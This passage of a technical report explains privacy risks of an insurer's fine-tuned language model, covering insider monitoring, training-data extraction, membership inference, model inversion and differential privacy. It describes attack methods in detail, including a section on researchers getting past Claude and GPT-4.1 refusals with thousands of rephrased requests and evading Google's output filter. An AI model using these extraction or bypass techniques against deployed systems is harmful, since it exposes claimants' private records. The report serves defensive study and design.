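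A cap is nearly useless against the theft of designs. The trial evidence against Ding covered more than 2,000 pages. At 100 kilobytes a page, a generous estimate, 2,000 pages would take up 200 megabytes, a thousandth of the size of the weights, and could be sent over the slow connection in 27 minutes.

Two-person approval also suits weights better than documents that engineers read all day. Few people have a good reason to copy the whole weights file, so a second engineer can reasonably ask why each time. Requiring a second signature for every document would bring work to a halt or, more likely, lead people to approve requests automatically. Even for weights, the approver has to be willing to refuse a colleague, and people do favours for colleagues without asking many questions. Another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China, which made it look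 as if he was at work. The approver should therefore come from a different team and see exactly what will be copied and where it will go.

### Finding five people among 10,000

Behavioural monitoring is meant to catch misuse that other controls miss. The software learns what is normal for each employee, such as working hours, files opened and questions put to the assistant, and raises an alarm when something changes. Li allegedly made a large upload, deleted logs and resigned within four days, which would have given the software several changes to detect.

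But malicious insiders are likely to be far rarer than sensitive prompts, so false alarms are an even bigger problem here than with a prompt filter. Suppose that 5 of the insurer's 10,000 staff are malicious, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 4 or 5 malicious employees and about 100 honest ones, so an investigator who assumes that a flagged employee is guilty will be wrong about 22 times out of 23.

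A second test can improve these odds. If an investigator checks all the flagged staff against another, independent signal with the same error rates, about four guilty people and one innocent person remain. In practice, signals are rarely independent. For example, an employee working late to finish a project before leaving will open unusual files, upload more than usual and hand in a resignation, all for honest reasons.

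It is often better to monitor fewer people. If only 200 engineers can reach the weights and one of them is a thief, the same detector produces about two false alarms, few enough for an investigator to look into each one properly and discreetly. This is another reason to apply least privilege, and staff may welcome it because employees who lose access they never used also escape the closest monitoring.

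Monitoring also intrudes on employees' privacy. To establish what is normal, the software has to record the behaviour of thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Prompts are especially revealing, since an employee may ask the company's assistant how to word a request for sick leave or whether a manager's conduct counts as harassment. The security staff who can read these records are insiders too, and could misuse them. Employees who feel watched may also move their questions to a personal chatbot.

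The insurer's customers have privacy too, and a thief in the claims department may expose thousands of them. That justifies some monitoring, but hardly a running score of every employee's behaviour. In Ding's case, Google already collected badge scans, login locations and network activity on its staff, and regularly assessed much of this with automated tools and human analysts. An ordinary search of his network history finally exposed the old uploads, after someone had a specific reason to look.

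The insurer can get most of the benefit at a lower cost by continuously monitoring only the few people who can copy the weights, the training file or the whole claims database. It can log everyone's prompts and file access, tell staff that it does so, and keep the records for a fixed period. Reading the records would require a stated reason and the agreement of a second person from outside the security team. Someone who steals data slowly, has a narrow job and has an ordinary reason to open each file may still go undetected.

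## How training data is extracted from a model

*Training-data extraction* means getting a model to reproduce examples that it memorised during training. Fine-tuning left part of the text of the insurer's past claims in the model's weights, so anyone who can send the model prompts can try to recover it without access to the training file. A claims handler could try this through the ordinary chat window, and a thief with a stolen copy of the weights could do so without the insurer seeing the attempt.

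### Why models memorise

In training, software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction for each token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. General patterns are enough to predict most text. For example, a model can predict "sincerely" after "Yours" without storing any particular letter. But no pattern predicts the last six digits of a claimant's phone number, so the model can learn to predict them only by storing them in its weights. Rare strings like these are often the ones people most want to keep private.

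Training on a string once adjusts the model only slightly, and training on other examples tends to erase that adjustment, so most strings that appear once cannot be recovered. But Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models generate a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once.

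Larger models also memorise more. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens, and tested models of several sizes that had been trained on it. Given the text before each item, a model with 160 million weights reproduced 2.7% of the items exactly, and one with 6.9 billion reproduced 13.6%. A model's design also affects how much it leaks. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, report that models which fill in masked tokens over several steps leak much less personal data than models which write from left to right, as nearly all commercial ones do.

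Fine-tuning on a small private collection makes memorisation more likely, because the text contains many strings that no pattern predicts and training usually repeats it several times. If a claimant's phone number appears in ten letters and training makes three passes, the model trains on that number 30 times. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuned models revealed more personal data than their base models. Many companies fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In a student thesis, *AI Safety*, Savine (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 on texts about drug side effects and found that a larger set of added weights increased memorisation, though with diminishing returns.

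It is less clear whether fine-tuning also brings back text from a model's original training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuning leading commercial models made them reproduce copyrighted books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) calls the main claims incorrect and objects to how the experimenters measured memorisation and extracted the text. It also says the original paper gives too little detail to tell whether its claims are wrong or only overstated. The insurer therefore has no good reason yet to base plans on these claims.

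### Definitions and the standard test

Reported extraction rates depend heavily on how extraction is defined. *Verbatim* extraction requires the output to match the training text exactly. A tester measures *discoverable* extraction by giving the model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. This test requires the training data, so it suits a developer auditing its own model. *Extractable* memorisation has usually meant text that an attacker can get out of the model without having the training data.

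*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses the term *k-eidetic memorisation* when someone can extract a string that appears in at most *k* training examples. Extraction is more worrying when *k* is low, because a string that appears in only one document may have no other copy outside the owner's files. A licence agreement that appears in 10,000 documents is already public.

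In the standard test of discoverable extraction, the tester takes 100 tokens from the training data and splits them into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each, or about 38 words. The tester then prompts the model with the prefix and counts a success if the model generates the suffix word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure both in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models.

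Testers usually run it with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the likeliest next token, so each passage either passes or fails. Chatbots normally sample instead, choosing among likely tokens at random, and a passage that doesn't appear on the first attempt may appear on the fiftieth. *Probabilistic extraction* measures this chance. Let *q* be the probability that one sample reproduces the whole suffix, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. All of *n* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

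1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

To succeed with probability *p*, an attacker therefore needs at least log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) attempts.

Suppose the model gives the right token an average probability of 0.87. (The average here is the geometric mean, because the probabilities multiply.) Over 50 tokens, *q* is 0.87^50, or about 0.00095, which looks negligible. But an attacker has an even chance of success after about 730 attempts and a 95% chance after about 3,200, and a simple script can send that many prompts. Small changes in the average make an enormous difference:

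| Average probability per token | Chance that one sample gives all 50 tokens | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 9 |
| 0.87 | 0.00095 | about 730 |
| 0.70 | 0.000000018 | about 39 million |
| 0.50 | 0.0000000000000009 | about 780 trillion |

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, can be faster than sampling. If each of the 50 tokens in the suffix has a probability of 0.87, each is the most likely choice, so greedy decoding reproduces the suffix on the first attempt. But if even one correct token is only the second most likely, greedy decoding will miss the passage no matter how often the tester repeats the prompt, while sampling may still find it.

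The chance of extracting a secret depends on its length as much as on the probability the model gives each token. A phone number might take eight tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.87, a single sample will reproduce the whole number about a third of the time. Short secrets are therefore much easier to extract than paragraphs. A model is also more likely to produce them by chance, which makes many published figures for personal data harder to interpret.

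### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large demonstration. The researchers generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They ranked the passages using a form of membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. They checked 1,800 of the top-ranked passages by searching the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training set. Of these, 604 contained memorised text, including 32 with contact details such as addresses or phone numbers. The share is high because the researchers had picked the most suspicious passages, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary output contains memorised text. The more lasting result was that some of the recovered strings had appeared in only one training document.

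*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) used the prefix test on a family of open models with up to 6 billion weights to measure what makes extraction more likely. The share of passages recovered rose steadily with each tenfold increase in model size. It also rose with the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prefix. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of prefix and 65% when given 450. For this test, the researchers had deliberately chosen many passages that were repeated in the training data. They estimated that the model had memorised at least 1% of the whole training set.

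Chatbots can also reveal their training data, although the prefix test mostly fails on them because their developers train them to answer a user rather than continue a text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a repetitive kind of request that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce unrelated passages, some of them from its training data. The researchers couldn't see OpenAI's training set, so they compared the output with a very large substitute assembled from public collections and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, some with personal contact details. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters.

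### Whole books from four commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract much longer texts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini and Grok complied. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers automatically sent altered versions of the request until one worked. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 versions with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. If the answer followed the book closely enough, they kept asking the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

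Their score is the share of the whole book extracted in near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book. The costs cover only the continuation stage.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
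| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table doesn't rank the models by risk, because each result comes from a single run with settings that the researchers tuned separately for each model to extract as much text as possible. They also chose mostly books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. They recovered more than 94% of four books from Claude, and two of those books are still under copyright in the United States.

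The low figure for GPT-4.1 is partly due to its refusals. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 words. The researchers extracted more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, because the model sometimes complied with a request it had earlier refused. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the text is missing from the weights.

### Telling memory from guesswork

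A model can also produce a training passage without having memorised it. If a prompt is a letter ending in "Yours", the next word will be "sincerely" or "faithfully" whether or not that letter was in the training set. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026) that a match is evidence of memorisation only after a comparison with similar text from outside the training set. The model can't have memorised the outside text, so the rate at which it reproduces that text shows how often guessing alone can produce a match.

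An extreme example is a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model repeats new text just as well as training text, almost perfectly in both cases, so its success is not evidence of memorization. Researchers found the same flaw in a more serious method, which searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a given sentence. The method worked on a famous quotation from a hockey player, but it also worked on something a basketball player said long after the model's training had ended.

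The comparison works as follows. The researchers collect *N* passages from outside the training set that resemble the ones under test in source, format and length. They run the same procedure on all of them and record how probable the model finds each passage. For a suspected training passage, they then calculate

(1 + number of outside passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1).

A small result means almost no passage outside the training set does as well. With 5,000 outside passages, the smallest possible result is 1/5,001, about 0.02%.

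Cooper and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2, an open model with a public training set, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training ended and 5,000 from afterwards. With suffixes of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be guesswork. Suffixes of 50 tokens detected less extraction but gave almost no false positives. The rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one match behind the second figure turned out to be text that had been in the training data.

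The same method also finds memorised text that nobody could extract. By comparing *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author, the researchers found evidence that the open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet an attacker allowed 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. The researchers' weakest evidence came from passages with a probability of around 10^−21 or less of being generated in one attempt. At 10^−21, an attacker making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of success. The researchers therefore propose calling text *extractable* only if it passes the comparison and an attacker could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts.

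Most of the earlier demonstrations hold up well by this standard. The ChatGPT passages were at least 50 tokens long, and the prompts contained nothing from them. The book experiment required 100 words, and the researchers also tried the procedure on a novel published after the models' training ended, where it failed on all four models. One novel is a small comparison, but chance does not plausibly explain 6,000 consecutive words. Some of the 604 GPT-2 passages are more doubtful, particularly short or formulaic ones.

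Results for alignment data are harder to judge. These are the curated examples that developers use late in training to shape a model's behaviour and skills, and they can be a valuable trade secret. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 with only the formatting that normally opens a user's turn and collected a million outputs. Comparing the outputs' wording with the training examples revealed almost no extraction, but a score for similarity of meaning suggested at least ten times as much. In one case, the model reproduced a training example's maths question and worked solution almost unchanged, but with different wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. The researchers also recovered some questions word for word from a second model.

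However, the researchers did not measure how similar the outputs were to comparable examples from outside the training set. Outputs generated without the user formatting still had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.892 with it, so much of a high score may come from the common style of such questions. A competitor may not care whether an output copies a training example or only resembles one, because on seven of eight benchmarks, a smaller model trained on about 930,000 of the generated examples performed about as well as one trained on the original data. But the difference matters a great deal to someone who claims that a model has leaked a particular person's record.

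### One customer's record

Extracting Harry Potter from a model is a poor guide to the insurer's risk, because copies and quotations of the book are all over the web, whereas a claim file may exist only in the insurer's systems. Harming a claimant also takes far less text than reproducing a novel, since a name and a diagnosis are enough.

Subramani and colleagues found that the largest model reproduced almost 20% of the email addresses and between 3% and 5% of the phone numbers. They did not run a comparison with addresses outside the training set, so the email figure may include addresses the model guessed rather than memorized. If a web page names Jane Doe and her employer, for example, "jane.doe@" followed by the company's domain is a good guess.

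*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in 32 languages on an older family of multilingual models. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. By the paper's measure of overlap, the prompt already contained an average of 90% of the email address when the model got it right, compared with 50% when it failed. Many of the phone numbers it reproduced came after a fax number that differed by one or two digits. When the researchers excluded prompts with such clues, recovery fell to almost zero.

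That is reassuring for people whose details appeared once or twice on the web, but we can infer little from it about a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records, where repetition is much heavier. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) studied this case in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained four models of 1 to 2 billion weights on it in three passes. Then they gave each model the text that preceded a planted item and asked for the missing value.

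Google's Gemma 2 model reproduced 47% of the items that had appeared five times and 88% of those that had appeared ten times. Meta's Llama 3.2 reproduced 16% at five appearances, 64% at ten and 95% at twenty. The newer Gemma 3 reproduced close to 0% at up to ten appearances and 62% at fifty. VaultGemma was originally trained with a formal privacy guarantee, but it still reproduced 46% at fifty because the guarantee doesn't cover data that a customer adds later.

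In a further test with Gemma 2, Noor and colleagues used the same 50 items at every level of repetition. The model reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 98% after fifty. Guessing can't explain the increase, since the items were equally easy to guess at every level. The setting favoured the attacker, who knew the exact preceding text and could use the same form of request as in training. Larger models may behave differently.

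*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the frequency of personal data in the training set was a poor predictor of leaks. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can be true. In real records, frequently repeated items also differ from the others in length, format and context, which can hide the effect of repetition. An experiment that changes only the number of copies removes these differences. The insurer should expect repetition to raise the risk for any given phone number, but it can't rely on counts to predict which phone numbers will leak.

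Claimants with the longest disputes are probably the most exposed. A woman who fought the insurer for three years may have her phone number in 20 letters in the fine-tuning file, alongside details of her injury, while a man who settled after one letter may appear there only once. The attacker wouldn't need to see her file to write a good prompt, because anyone who has received a letter from the insurer knows its layout and only has to add her name.

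The little evidence available on medical records doesn't settle whether a hospital's or an insurer's own model would leak a patient's record. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that medical models memorise more of their training text than the general models they were built from. But the examples it describes are public text, such as medication instructions, and 192 of them are copies of a single website disclaimer. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) mentions an earlier attempt to extract patients' identifiers from a language model trained on medical data. Basic prompts didn't work, though the experimenters thought more advanced attacks might.

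The insurer can test whether its own model has memorised training data before releasing it. Engineers can add canaries, which are unique fake secrets such as made-up phone numbers, to the training file, repeating some more often than others, and keep a matching set out of it. After training, they try to extract both sets. If the model produces the planted numbers far more often than the others, it has memorised them, and real numbers that appear equally often in the file are probably at risk too.

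### Defences and how they fail

The cheapest defence is deduplication, which means removing repeated passages before training. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that deduplication can greatly reduce extraction. It works best on exact copies, such as an email that 15 people have forwarded. It does much less for the woman with 20 letters, because each letter is different and only her name and phone number recur. To protect her, the engineers would have to count how often each person's details appear, then either drop some of her letters or replace the details. Training on the same data several times also brings back some of the repetition that deduplication removed.

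Removing personal data before training is a stronger measure, because a model can't memorise a phone number that isn't in its training data, but it is difficult to find all of that data. The detector that Subramani and colleagues built flagged about 1.28 million strings in the Pile as US or Canadian phone numbers, but they estimate that only 278,000 were real. It did better on email addresses, with roughly three in four correct. These figures cover only the flagged strings, so they don't show how many real numbers the detector missed. Names and injuries are even harder to find because they have no fixed format.

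Even a name that the software removes may be recoverable. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* cites attacks that reconstructed removed names and other details from the surrounding text with high accuracy. The insurer fine-tuned its model to learn how its letters should read, which doesn't require real claimants, so its main defence should be to replace names, numbers, dates and places with invented ones. This would keep nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning, and anything the software missed would be surrounded by false details.

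Developers can also change the training process. A method called Goldfish leaves some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so the model never learns to predict them and tends to depart from the original text partway through a memorised passage. This reduces word-for-word copying but does not guarantee its prevention. Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much a single record can change what the trained model reveals, but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

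Output filters work after training, checking each answer and blocking text that matches protected material. Ahmed and colleagues encountered one in Google's service, which sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted text. They got past it by changing their settings and rewording their requests. With Claude, asking for shorter pieces was enough to avoid refusals. Filters that look for exact matches have a more basic weakness, since an answer can reveal the same information in a different style or with a few words changed. For example, a sentence saying that a named man hurt his back and settled for £40,000 may match nothing in the training file. As *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* notes, a test of word-for-word copying doesn't reliably predict what someone can learn by asking ordinary questions.

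The insurer's assistant has to show phone numbers to handlers who need them, so a filter that blocked every number would make it useless. A better filter allows a phone number or policy number only if it appears in the documents that the software retrieved for that request, within the user's permissions. Any other number is either invented or leaked, so blocking it doesn't hinder the handler. This check doesn't need a list of protected records, which would itself be worth stealing. Like any output filter, it can't stop a thief who steals the weights and runs the model without it.

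Unlearning is an attempt to remove particular text from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Engineers typically train the model a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, while trying to preserve its other abilities. However, this may only suppress the text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness and found that on average 21% of the knowledge meant to be forgotten remained. When they stored the weights in 4 bits each, a routine way to shrink a model, the figure rose to 83%. Rounding the weights undid many of the small changes that unlearning had made. An engineer who tests the full-size model and then deploys a compressed one could therefore restore a deleted record without noticing.

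Retraining a model the size of GPT-6 or Claude for every deletion request is infeasible, so developers have reason to keep working on unlearning. But the insurer can repeat its fine-tuning without the former customer's claim. If it used LoRA, the claims affected only the added weights, so its engineers need to replace only those. They must also delete every copy of the replaced weights, including backups and any copy the inference provider holds.

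## Inferring whose data trained a model, and how differential privacy limits it

An attacker can sometimes determine that a person's record was in a model's training data without being able to extract any of the record. This is called membership inference, and it does harm when the developer chose the data for a sensitive reason. If a clinic trains a model only on letters to patients with HIV, anyone who establishes that a man's letter was among them learns that he has HIV, even if the letter is about a broken wrist.

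The insurer fine-tuned its model on ordinary claims, so membership in the training set reveals little more than that someone once made a claim. If the insurer trained a second model only on claims under investigation for fraud, membership in that training set would identify the claimant as a suspect.

The attacker needs a copy of the record, or a close guess at its wording, to run the test. A former husband may have an old letter from the insurer, but a stranger usually won't, which makes membership inference a narrower threat than extraction. The test also has legitimate uses, since a patient can run it on their own letter and a developer can run it on the whole training file to see how much the model leaks.

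### The likelihood-ratio attack

A model's *loss* on a record measures how badly it predicts the record. For a language model, the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the record's actual tokens. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so the simplest attack classifies any record with a low enough loss as a member of the training set. But a letter made of standard paragraphs has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and a letter about a rare injury may keep a high loss even after training.

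In 2017 Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which provide a better basis for comparison. The attacker trains several models similar to the target, and so knows which records each one was trained on. The attacker then trains a separate network to tell a model's outputs on its training records from its outputs on other records. This method still does not account for how hard each record is to predict.

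Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrected this with the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which sets a separate standard for every record. The attacker trains many reference models, half of them on data that includes the record and half on data that leaves it out. Each model has some loss on the record, so the attacker gets two groups of losses and fits a bell curve to each. (For image classifiers, the researchers first rescaled the model's confidence, because raw losses don't follow a bell curve.) The attacker then measures the target model's loss on the record and calculates

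likelihood ratio = (density of this loss under the "included" curve) / (density under the "left out" curve).

If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the record a member.

For example, reference models trained on a certain letter might have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and those trained without it an average of 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.1, the ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence that the letter was in the training data. For a letter made of standard paragraphs, the two averages might be 2.0 and 2.05. The same loss of 2.1 gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is no evidence either way.

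Training the reference models takes most of the computation, although the same models can be used to test many records if each record is in the training data of half of them. In a version that needs less computation, the attacker trains only models that leave the record out and checks whether the target model's loss on that record would be unusual among them. Carlini and colleagues found that this version identified at most 20% fewer training-set members than the full attack.

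### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers long judged these attacks by their accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues showed that this measure can be misleading when they ran the simple loss attack on a classifier of small photographs. The attack was right 60% of the time, but of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which it rates most likely to be members, only 48% were members. It was reliable only for the photographs with the highest loss, which it correctly identified as non-members.

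Accuracy also doesn't show who is at risk. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and tosses a coin for everyone else is 50.05% accurate overall. So is an attack that is right 50.05% of the time about each person, but it doesn't expose anyone.

A better measure is the true positive rate, the share of actual members that the attack identifies, at a low false positive rate, the share of non-members that it wrongly declares members. Carlini and colleagues used it to score the older attacks again. These are the results for CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs in 100 categories:

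| Attack | Accuracy | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss threshold | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The simple attack is more accurate than the 2017 method but identifies no members. LiRA is only 8 percentage points more accurate than the 2017 method but finds 17 times as many members. But on a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, LiRA found only 1.4% of members at the same false positive rate.

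### Large pretrained models

Early tests on large language models produced contradictory results. Some found attacks barely better than guessing, while others reported an AUC of about 0.8. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is also an average, with the weakness just described.

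The scores may be low because pretraining typically goes through an enormous collection of text only once or a few times, so a single document changes the weights very little.

Many of the high scores came from a flaw in the tests. *CheckMIABench* (2026) describes a popular test, WikiMIA, which used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The newer articles mention people and events that the older ones couldn't, so a simple program that counts words could separate the two groups without consulting the model. An attack that did well on WikiMIA may therefore have detected how old an article was rather than whether it was in the training data.

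*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed this clue by taking members and non-members from the same sources, matching them on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, and checking the non-members against the full training data of OLMo 2. A word-counting program then scored 0.50, no better than chance. Two of the 18 attacks tied for best, with an average AUC of only 0.68. One of them, among the simplest tested, compares the model's loss on a text with how far ordinary compression software can shrink that text. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text.

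These attacks used fairly little compute, so a stronger one might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models so that they could run LiRA on language models with up to 1 billion weights. When they trained the target as developers usually do, with one pass over a suitably large dataset, the AUC stayed below 0.7. The two studies agree, which suggests that the signal itself is weak, though the largest commercial models are far bigger than any that Hayes and colleagues attacked.

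The verdict on a document could also switch from member to non-member depending on the random order of the training data. This makes the method poor evidence for a writer or patient who wants to prove that a developer used a particular text.

More passes over the training data made the attack stronger. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Ten passes raised another model's AUC from 0.57 to 0.80.

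### Membership and extraction

An attacker can sometimes infer that a passage was in a model's training data even when extracting the text is impractical. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 passages LiRA rated most likely to be members were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the most extractable of these passages word for word.

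Membership inference might still help with extraction by picking out the real training text among a model's many outputs, which is how the 2021 attack on GPT-2 used it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* measured the benefit on 1,000 passages that each appeared once in the training data of an open model. The researchers generated 20 continuations for each passage and used different scores to choose one. Choosing the continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best of the more elaborate scores.

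The scores were more useful for judging whether the chosen continuation was correct. With a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong answers, the best score kept 41% of the right ones, and plain probability kept 37%. The researchers also fine-tuned two small models on company emails and extracted phone numbers from the models. Probability alone separated the correct numbers from the wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91. An attacker who extracts a phone number from the insurer's model can therefore judge fairly well whether it is real, if the interface shows token probabilities.

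### Fine-tuned models

The repetition that makes fine-tuned models memorise more also makes membership easier to detect. The attacker can also often use the public base model as an ideal reference model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that uses this, running each text through two models and needing no training.

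The attack compares the two models only at tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, because both models predict easy tokens well, so those tokens provide little evidence of membership. If the fine-tuned model trained on the text, the correct token has often become more likely, say from 2% to 10%, even though the model still ranks another token higher. The attacker adds up these increases in log-probability, divides the total by the sum of the decreases, and treats a high ratio as a sign of membership.

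The attack's success depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. When Ilić and colleagues adjusted all 7 billion weights of Llama 2 on a set of news articles, the attack identified 99.0% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate. When they used LoRA, it identified 17.6%. For GPT-2, the share fell from 82.6% to 1.5%. LoRA is therefore a sensible default for the insurer, but its protection is uneven. On another set of news texts, the attack identified 46.7% of the training texts for a LoRA version of Llama 2.

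The reliability of a positive result depends on how many of the tested people were in the data. Suppose an attacker tests letters from 1,000 people, 50 of whom were in the insurer's fine-tuning file. At the 17.6% rate, the attack correctly identifies about 9 people and wrongly identifies 9 or 10 others, so only about half of its positive results are correct. At the 99% rate, it identifies nearly all of the 50 and still wrongly identifies only 9 or 10 others.

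Developers can monitor the risk of membership inference without running an attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success on classifiers was closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. The insurer's engineers could keep some claims out of the training data, compare the two losses during fine-tuning, and stop when the gap starts to widen.

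### Recovering a face or a missing detail

*Model inversion* means reconstructing features of the training data from a model's outputs or internals. In the best-known example, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked face recognition models, which take a photograph and return a confidence for each name they were trained to recognise. The attackers picked a name, started from an arbitrary image, and gradually changed its pixels to raise the confidence for that name. This produced a blurred but recognisable portrait of the person.

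Inversion recovers what is typical of a category, which Carlini and colleagues distinguish from recovering an individual training example. The portrait violated privacy because each category in a face recogniser is one person, so the typical face is that person's face. If the insurer had a model that sorted claims by injury, inverting the category "back injury" would produce a typical back-injury claim rather than any particular person's claim.

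Later attacks search with an image generator trained on public photographs, which keeps the results realistic. But sharper portraits are not necessarily more accurate, because the generator can add a plausible nose or hairline that the target model never learned.

An attacker may also try to infer one missing detail about a real person, which *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls *attribute inference*. If the attacker knows a claimant's age, job and settlement, they can try each possible injury and see which best fits the model's output. A correct guess doesn't prove that the model leaked the claimant's record. If the claimant is a roofer and roofers often hurt their backs, a model trained on other roofers' claims would support the same guess.

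If the guess would be just as good had the developer left out the man's record, the attacker has learned only about roofers in general from the model, and deleting the man's claim wouldn't help him. Differential privacy expresses this comparison as a mathematical requirement.

### What differential privacy promises

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

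Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Under differential privacy, including a record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its probability without that record, plus a small allowance δ. A lower ε means stronger privacy. If both ε and δ were zero, the data could not affect the model, so training would be pointless.

With 100,000 claims, the insurer should choose an allowance δ far below 1/100,000. A program that picked one claim at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε at zero and δ at 1/100,000.

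The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. An attacker examines the trained model and says "member" or "not a member". Let *S* be all the models for which the attacker would say "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of getting a model in *S* is the true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

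true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The proof makes no assumption about the attacker's method, computing power or prior knowledge, so the limit also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet. With δ close to zero, it works out as follows:

| ε | Most true positives at 1% false positives | Most true positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
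| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
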